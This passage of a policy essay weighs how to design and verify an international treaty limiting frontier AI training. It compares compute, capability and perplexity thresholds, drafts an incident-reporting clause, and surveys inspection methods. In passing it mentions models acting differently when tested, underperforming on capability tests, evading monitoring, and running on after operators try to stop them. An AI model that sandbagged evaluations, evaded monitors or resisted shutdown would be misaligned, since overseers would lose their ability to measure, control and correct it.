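Chinese official language has moved more steadily in one direction, toward an emphasis on AI safety. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched an AI governance initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. The Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety in July 2024, and in April 2025 Xi told the party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

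That month an essay in Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

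The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to argue for limits, but it does not impose any. Chinese policy has also been steady under one leader, Xi Jinping, who has held power since 2012. The 2009 findings of Leeds and colleagues suggest that the greater danger would come with a successor who relied on different groups for support. A new leader from within the Communist Party might rely on the same groups, so a succession would not necessarily endanger an agreement. But if Xi decided to abandon one, Chinese courts and the legislature would be unlikely to stop him.

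### Companies for and against limits

Some scholars think international commitments work by mobilising people at home who want the government to comply. Stephen Chaudoin points out in a working paper, discussed on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva (2013), that those who stand to lose can mobilise too. In AI, the likely losers include some of the world's richest companies.

American AI companies have both opposed and proposed limits on AI. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. In November 2026 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can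 get*). A company can consistently want limits that it helps to write and oppose those that a legislature writes, but these positions give a drafter little assurance that the company would support a particular treaty.

Companies also face a legal risk if they jointly limit their AI development. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A limit written into law would reduce that risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another.

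Companies will probably defend a limit only while it binds their competitors, both at home and in China. A company that thinks it could overtake the leader has a strong reason to lobby for withdrawal from the agreement. Drafters can build other support for the agreement by giving lasting work to auditors and safety evaluators, although these groups will be much smaller than the companies they inspect.

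### Making an agreement harder to undo

In the alliances that Leeds and Savun studied, the roughly three quarters that were formally ratified were not clearly less likely than the rest to end in abrogation. They were 60% less likely to end in renegotiation, though the evidence for that is weaker than for most of the study's other results. Ratification could therefore make an AI agreement harder to adjust after a power shift without making the parties more likely to keep it. Drafters can reduce that problem by putting numbers such as compute thresholds in an annex that the parties can revise without ratifying the whole treaty again.

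These results are weak evidence about the US Senate, because 64% of the alliances had no democratic member, and a dictator's parliament may ratify whatever it receives. In the United States, neither party has held enough Senate seats since the 1960s to reach the required two-thirds vote alone. A treaty that passes therefore has support in both parties, and much of the benefit may come from that support rather than from the vote itself.

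Governments sometimes choose a stronger commitment because they expect to lose power. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, studied alliances from 1945 to 2003. Governments were more likely to sign a defence pact, rather than a looser promise to consult, when they expected to leave office soon and their likely successors had different views of the alliance. An assessor who sees strong terms should therefore check whether the opposition accepts them, since its disagreement may be the reason they were included.

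Writing a treaty duty into domestic law offers a different protection. Even after a president leaves a treaty, only Congress can repeal the statute that implements it. Congress can also restrict withdrawal itself. In December 2023 it passed a law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although it is unclear whether the courts would uphold it.

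Three American states have already enacted laws that impose safety duties on large AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
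| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law shows how a rule can outlast the government that made it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and the state adopted it eight months after Trump revoked that order. A future federal agreement to share incident reports could draw on information that companies already have to collect.

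The state laws cannot replace a treaty, because none of them caps training and a state cannot bind the United States to a promise to China. Congress could also override the laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Democrats control the governments of all three states, so the laws are not evidence of support in both parties. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation is better evidence. But the senators were defending the states' right to regulate, and many of them might oppose an international limit.

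An agency with its own budget can keep officials working on an agreement after the politicians who made it have left office, but a hostile government can still stop the work. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau funding that does not depend on annual votes, and the Supreme Court upheld that funding in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head told its staff to stop nearly all their work.

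An international agency is safer from a change of government in any one country. The IAEA's inspectors went on monitoring Iran's nuclear programme after the United States left the deal, and the remaining parties learned from their reports when Iran began to exceed the limits. This is a reason to have a body funded by several governments verify an AI agreement, so that if one government withdraws its money, the others still receive the body's reports.

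## Deciding what to promise and which states must join

Drafters of an AI agreement must decide how much it requires of states, how precisely it defines those requirements, and which governments must accept it before it takes effect. A demanding promise from two states may achieve more than an easy one from every state, but governments are more likely to break the demanding one.

### Narrow promises and vague ones

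Some governments promise to fight only against a named enemy or in a named region, as the United States did in SEATO. Others leave their response open by promising only to confer. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) found that 45% of defence pacts applied only in specified circumstances. Of all alliances that required states to coordinate against an adversary, 32% promised no more than consultation. Under the Anglo-French agreement of 1912, for example, military staffs planned to fight together, but the text made clear that neither government was committed to doing so.

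Democracies favour both kinds of promise. Chiba and colleagues suggest that a leader who knows which wars voters would support can promise to fight only in those, while a leader who cannot foresee the circumstances will prefer to promise consultation. Governments find it hard to foresee what AI will do in two years, which may be one reason they have promised little more than consultation so far.

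Narrowing a promise can raise its fulfilment rate without changing what anyone does. Suppose a promise to fight covers 100 crises, and the ally would fight in 60 of them with or without a treaty. If the drafters foresee 30 of the other 40 and exclude them, the fulfilment rate rises from 60% to 86% (60 of 70), but the ally still fights in the same 60. Enemies can also read the treaty and learn where the ally has not promised to fight.

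Vague wording makes a broken promise hard to identify. Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* sorts the alliances of 1816 to 2000 by their purpose and by what triggers them. Some aim to compel an adversary to act and others to deter it from acting.

| Type of promise | What the allies promise | Association with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Compel, unconditional | Support in any war, as in the German-Italian Pact of Steel of 1939 | Members 249% more likely to start a conflict |
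| Compel, conditional | Force if the adversary refuses a demand, as when Britain and France told the Netherlands to leave Belgium in 1832 | No clear relationship |
| Deter, unconditional | Help even before an attack, as Britain and Poland promised in August 1939 if Germany became a "clear menace" | Can increase violent conflict |
| Deter, conditional | Help once the adversary attacks | Outsiders 18% less likely to start a conflict with a member |
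| Deter, probabilistic | Help that an ally may lawfully withhold even after an attack | No deterrent effect |

The United States often makes probabilistic promises. In its 1954 treaty with Taiwan, it promised to meet the common danger "in accordance with its constitutional processes", a phrase that appears in many American alliances. Benson reads this as a promise to "maybe intervene", because Congress could refuse. Benson classes 45 of 260 defence pacts as probabilistic.

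The phrase reassures senators that a treaty does not take away Congress's power to declare war, and it did not stop the United States from helping Taiwan in 1958. Similar wording would do more harm in an agreement to limit AI. If a government promised to cap training runs "in accordance with national law" and its legislature never restricted AI companies, those companies could exceed the cap without the government breaking its promise.

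Benson's results only modestly favour a clear trigger. An 18% reduction is small, and states choose the wording that suits their situation, so the wording may not be the cause. The result for unconditional promises also suggests that a clause letting a party abandon its limit whenever it feels threatened would invite both sides to act on suspicion. Specifying the evidence that releases a party from the limit would be safer.

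A promise can be both precise and broad. For example, a ban on every training run above a stated size covers every developer.

### What an AI limit could measure

A precise limit needs a quantity that both sides can calculate the same way. The main candidates are the computation used in training, scores on capability tests, and prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

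| | Compute threshold | Capability test | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic operations used in training | What a model can do on set tasks | Errors in predicting text after the first stage of training |
| When developers know the result | Before training, approximately | Mostly after training | During training |
| How it ages | Better methods need less computation for the same ability | Models approach the top score | Later training makes models with the same loss more capable |
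| How a party could game it | Divide a run into parts, or train on another model's outputs | Train on the questions, or have the model underperform | Make the loss look worse without weakening the model |

Compute thresholds are quickly becoming outdated. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in Biden's order and California's law, and often far fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law adds the compute a developer uses for later modifications to that of the original training run, so some of these models may still cross its threshold. An international limit at the same level would miss most of the 2026 Claude models if it counted only single runs.

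Better software reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, an effect that Epoch AI measures. If the computation needed fell by two thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ within two years to stop models of the same ability. A lower limit would also cover more developers and smaller data centres, which are harder to monitor.

Capability tests measure something closer to what governments fear, but they become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was a standard test for years. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question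 correctly can't score much above 93%. If a treaty had set its threshold at 95% in 2020, it would never have applied to any model, however capable. A threshold of 85% would have covered nearly every leading model since 2023, without distinguishing between them.

An index that combines many tests, like Epoch AI's, can replace old tests with harder ones. The parties would then have to trust whoever chose the new tests. They would also have to trust the results, although models may behave differently when they detect a test.

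### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. For example, a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

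Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The milestone could be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage, which also predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. In alliance terms, the proposal is a conditional promise with a trigger and a condition for release. But Pachocki left the other measurements and the milestone open, so the proposal is still too vague for anyone to identify a breach.

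Perplexity does have an advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it the better basis because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computation more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz makes a similar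 point from OpenAI's data, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although almost three years separate them. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress in that time.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as that of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold. A cap might also slow companies less than this, because it would give them a reason to put more effort into later training.

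Kaplan thinks that shift would also be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan argues that developers could game the measure at almost no cost by changing their training methods so that a model's loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Davidmanheim notes that companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes losses per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.75. The parties could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also need a shared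 test text that no developer had trained on, because OpenAI used its own private code as its test text.

The problem with tokens is fixable, but Kaplan's objections rule out basing a limit on loss alone. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are sensible measures, though rivals would struggle to agree on how to assess the last two.

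Compute is the best choice for a binding limit between rivals, despite its faults. A government can apply it before a training run starts, and outsiders can at least estimate how many chips a country has. Capability scores and loss can be added as triggers for notification or talks. If crossing any one of the three thresholds is enough to trigger these, a developer would have to game all three to avoid them, but the parties would also face more false alarms.

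### A pair, a small group or every state

Each state that joins a limit removes a place where developers could avoid it, but also adds a government that might break it.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover the companies that develop nearly all the leading models. The two governments would need to bargain only with each other, and each could monitor the other and retaliate. Leeds found that major powers break their promises more often, which counts against this pairing, but no limit on frontier AI can work without these two countries. Such an agreement would leave developers in other countries free to catch up. It would also have to bind American and Chinese companies wherever they train, or the companies could move their largest training runs abroad.

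A small group could add the economies that supply what the AI industry depends on. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, South Korea makes the memory those chips need, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. With these members, the group could deny outsiders the means to build large data centres. Taiwan's membership would be difficult because China does not accept it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" in 2002, and an AI agreement could do the same.

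A small group without China would be easier to assemble, and its members would probably trust one another more. But it would restrain mainly the side that is already ahead, which is the outcome McBride and Thierer warn about.

A universal treaty would leave developers no country to move to outside its rules, but those rules would probably be only as strict as the least willing important state accepts. The poor record of multilateral alliances since 1945 is another reason for caution about broad membership, although much of that record comes from the Arab League. Because a reporting system can survive a few defections better than a training limit can, drafters should open the reporting duty to every state and apply the training limit only to the few states whose participation it needs.

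### When the treaty takes effect

A government will hesitate to ratify a limit if it might be the only one bound, so treaties delay entry into force until enough states, or particular states, have ratified.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it before it takes effect. This protects each of them from being bound while another is not, but it also gives each one a veto. The treaty has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it.

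The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required members to account for a share of emissions instead of naming the states that had to join. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36%, refused to join in 2001. The other countries reached the threshold when Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect the next year without the group's largest emitter.

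A rule based on shares of AI computing power could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's capacity, China had 15% and everyone else had 15%. If the treaty took effect once countries with 80% had joined, the United States could block it but China could not, because the United States and other countries with 10% would be enough. The treaty could then limit the United States but not its main rival. A drafter should name both countries as required members and use a share only to decide how many others must join.

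Requiring both named countries to ratify lets either one delay the treaty or demand concessions in return. To reduce that risk, the treaty could allow the states that have ratified to put the reporting duties into effect among themselves after two years. The limit itself should still take effect only once both countries have ratified.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified. States that stayed out might have attracted the industry that members were closing down, so the protocol restricted trade with them. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year, and later ban CFC exports to them and imports from them of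 products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.

The protocol also made joining easier. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. Industry developed affordable substitutes over the same years, so no one can say how much of this success the trade rules produced.

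An AI agreement could copy the trade rules by having members sell advanced chips, chip-making machines and large amounts of rented computing only to states that accept the limit. This would put pressure on countries that import their chips, but less on China, which already faces American export controls and makes some chips of its own. For China, access would have to serve as a reward for joining. States would also have a much stronger incentive to stay out, or to build an independent chip industry, than under the Montreal Protocol, because a state outside an AI limit might gain a military advantage, while one outside the Protocol could gain little more than cheap refrigerants.

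The protocol also offers a way to update thresholds that become outdated. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its lists, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. Parties to an AI agreement could lower a compute threshold in the same way, although the United States and China would each probably insist on a veto.

### Redrafting a duty to report incidents

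Suppose a draft treaty says, "Parties shall promptly report serious AI incidents." A government could comply by sending one line to a friendly state six months later, or by deciding that nothing serious had happened.

States faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, when the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, they adopted a convention that requires a government to notify the affected states, directly or through the IAEA, and lists what it must tell them. The convention's deadline is only "forthwith", and it leaves room to argue about how significant a release must be. An AI clause could be tighter:

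> Each Party shall notify the secretariat and all other Parties within 72 hours after a developer in its territory learns that an AI system (a) entered another organisation's computers without permission, or (b) kept running for more than one hour after its operator tried to stop it. The notice shall state when the event occurred, who developed the system, what it did, whether the operator has stopped it, and which outside computers it reached. Parties need not disclose model weights, source code, or attack methods that others could copy.

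The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 would clearly meet condition (a). Under the original sentence, American officials could have argued that the break-in was not serious.

| Element | Original wording | New wording | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents | Two named events | Parties can tell whether the duty applies | Covers trivial break-ins but misses other dangers, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen |
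| Deadline | "Promptly" | 72 hours after the developer learns of the event | Lateness is easy to establish, and others can protect their systems | Early notices will contain mistakes |
| Recipient | None named | The secretariat and all parties | A government cannot comply by telling only its friends | Rivals learn of a weakness before the developer has fixed it |
| Content | None specified | Five facts, with named exclusions | An empty notice is a breach | A government can misuse the exclusions to withhold facts |

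The deadline would also require changes to domestic law. A federal government that relied on California's 15-day rule could miss the treaty deadline by twelve days, and even New York's 72-hour rule would leave no time to pass the report on. Congress would have to require companies to tell the federal government within about 24 hours. The promise would be easier to keep if the deadline ran from when the government learned of the event, but governments would then have a reason not to ask companies about such events.

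No list of triggers will cover everything AI systems might do, so drafters can add a duty to meet within 48 hours if any party requests a meeting about an event not on the list. This duty would be broad, but it would require only a meeting, and it would be easy to check whether a government attended.

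## Making violations visible in time

Defence pacts have little need for inspectors, because allies can see whether a member joins the fighting. When Italy declared its neutrality in August 1914, its allies Germany and Austria-Hungary learned at once that it would not fight beside them. But a breach of a limit on AI training can stay secret, so the parties need a way to find out quickly what the others are doing.

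### The value of finding out early

The compliance condition used earlier for power shifts assumed that rivals respond to a breach after one period. Suppose instead that the breach stays hidden for k periods and brings the extra gain G in each of them. The government then receives C + G for k periods and D, its payoff from open racing, in every later one. Complying is at least as good when:

G ≤ δᵏ/(1 − δᵏ) × (C − D)

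With δ at 0.9 and C − D at 2, the gain that a government will forgo falls quickly as detection slows.

| Periods before detection (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tolerable gain per period | 18 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

A breach that gains a government 5 a period would not benefit it overall if rivals found the breach within three periods, but would if they took four. These figures are optimistic because they assume that cheating gives the government no advantage in the race that follows. If hidden training gives it a lasting lead, D rises and C − D shrinks. When C − D is 1, the agreement can deter a breach that takes four periods to find only if the gain is no more than 1.9 a period.

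Monitors rarely discover breaches on a fixed schedule. If they have the same chance p of noticing one in each period, the condition becomes G ≤ p × δ/(1 − δ) × (C − D). A 25% chance limits G to 4.5. Adding an equally good, independent method raises the combined chance to 44% and the limit to 7.9. Several mediocre methods can therefore match one good one, provided that the same deception does not defeat them all.

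In AI, detection may have to come within days. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips achieved 40% of that in training, the Huawei site at Horinger, which has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, would need about 36 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2, which is about 14 times as powerful, would need less than three. An inspector who visited every three months would usually arrive too late. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied gives the other side no warning.

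### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that governments seldom agree to as many inspections as they need because access that shows whether a state is cheating may also show where it is weak. A workable agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

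Their model states the first condition exactly. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and τ the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of having a deal, V is what success is worth to the cheater compared with being caught, and c is the cost of trying. A deal can keep a government honest if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλV − c

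With δ = 0.9, S = 10, V = 40 and c = 1, monitors must be able to notice at least 21% of unfinished efforts if secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, they must notice at least 61%. A technology with which cheating can succeed quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which exposes more secrets.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whose palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A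 refusal to admit inspectors is clearly weak evidence of cheating. But the war had other causes, so Coe and Vaynman are too confident in concluding that the two countries would have avoided it if inspections had not endangered the regime.

The same conflict limited what the great powers could agree on between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

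The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, but decided it could not accept them at its own plants. It then proposed continuous access to a single factory, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

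Politics helped too. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A 2026 book by Vaynman, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible. The domestic changes that threaten an existing agreement may therefore also make a new one possible.

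The lesson of the INF sensor for AI is that monitors should collect the answer to one question and as little else as possible. Daley calls this filterability, and adds that the inspected country must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that this can be done in a large data centre when the monitor is a rival state. Even a record of when chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI will later extract more information from the same record.

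### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and other disputes, including one over inspection procedures, also stood in the way. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

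Suppose, for illustration, that instruments detected 40 suspicious tremors in a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 34% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 64% chance. The difference is large, but nobody can calculate whether a 64% chance is enough. Daley describes both numbers of inspections as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

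Daley expects the same dispute to arise over AI, and to escalate. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Drafters can weaken this cycle by writing a standard into the treaty that specifies how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could still call the standard too low, but raising it each time an agreement was close would be harder.

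### Civil and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find out why states can limit some and not others. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

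| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for limits | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits that states check by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits often need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites: almost no limits |

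A technology's position in this table can change. Observers could easily identify early military satellites, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the bottom right-hand cell, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for years.

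They place AI in that cell too and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done. This forecast counts less against a training limit than it seems to, because a cap on every run above a certain size applies to civilian and military developers alike, so inspectors need not know what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easier to check but very expensive for the economy.

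A general training cap would solve only part of the problem, because inspectors would still have to distinguish large training runs from other heavy computing in buildings that may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

### Methods for checking AI limits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Monitors must confirm that a country has described its computing truthfully, that the computing it describes is allowed, that its known data centres do no other computing, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheater needs to get past only the weakest of these checks. The paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for months, and its methods may miss anything smaller.

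The table summarises the main methods, drawing on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a known site has | Usable now | Does not show what the chips compute |
| Chip records from factory to disposal | Whether many chips have gone missing | Could begin with new chips | Companies have already sold millions |
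| Sensors and network monitors attached to chips | Whether actual use matches declared use | Needs research and manufacturing | Imprecise, so smaller breaches may escape |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip ran, and on which data | Exists in limited form | Rivals cannot yet trust it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of breach | Usable now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
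| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | In use | Other countries may not believe the findings |

Later work has not changed which methods are readiest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and audits of the computing that cloud companies supply to customers as new. It suggests testing such methods on export controls before a treaty needs them. The American licensing rule of November 2026 is an obvious place to test them, because it already covers foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

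Baker and colleagues have the least confidence in security features built into the chips. These features would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in commercial products, and a rival may suspect that the manufacturer left a weakness on purpose. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

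Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose ways for rivals to trust such hardware. The rivals could design a separate security processor together, or each supply one of two processors whose outputs must match. Inspectors would also take apart one device in every thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, that sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. With ten altered devices, the chance is 1%. Sampling is therefore better suited to a limit on very large training runs than to a rule that someone could break with a few chips.

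Another approach is to monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timed digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The fingerprints are raw evidence, and monitors would need other tools to decide whether the work was allowed.

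Whistleblower programmes are valuable and need no new technology, but a treaty should not rely on them to expose violations quickly. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%, but with ten people it is only 10%. A government would keep a secret project small, and AI that automates research would make that easier. Even with a large project, proof can be slow to emerge. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet proof of it took years to reach the West.

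Using many methods also produces more false alarms. If each of six methods wrongly signalled a breach in 5% of years, at least one would do so in 26% of years. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a government that complies may still face punishment. Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation.

Most of these studies assess technical feasibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies methods for tracking chips and enforcing compute thresholds, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Those obstacles may matter more than the engineering, because Coe and Vaynman's cases failed when governments refused access that would have made monitoring effective.

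### Who should inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international organisation in 4.9%. Treaties with more parties used such inspectors in 47.4% of cases. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

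The data show what states agreed to but not how well it worked, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent observations. They still suggest dividing the work between the parties themselves and international bodies. For a training limit between the United States and China, precedent favours mutual inspection, while a reporting duty open to every state needs a shared secretariat. An international body could also run the cameras and sensors in both countries, because mutual visits alone would be too infrequent. Both countries would have to trust that body to keep their secrets, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that the UN's inspectors would do so.

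Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation with continuous monitoring, on-site inspections as a backup, and automatic triggers for special inspections. Automatic triggers are a good idea, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country that a great power protects. Staffing would be difficult because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

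From the first day, a US–China agreement could forbid concealment and interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance. Both terms would be useful without inspectors. The database contains seven clauses that forbid concealment and ten that forbid interference, all in two-party treaties.

### Duties that governments can check today

| Duty | Can other governments check it now? |
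|---|---|
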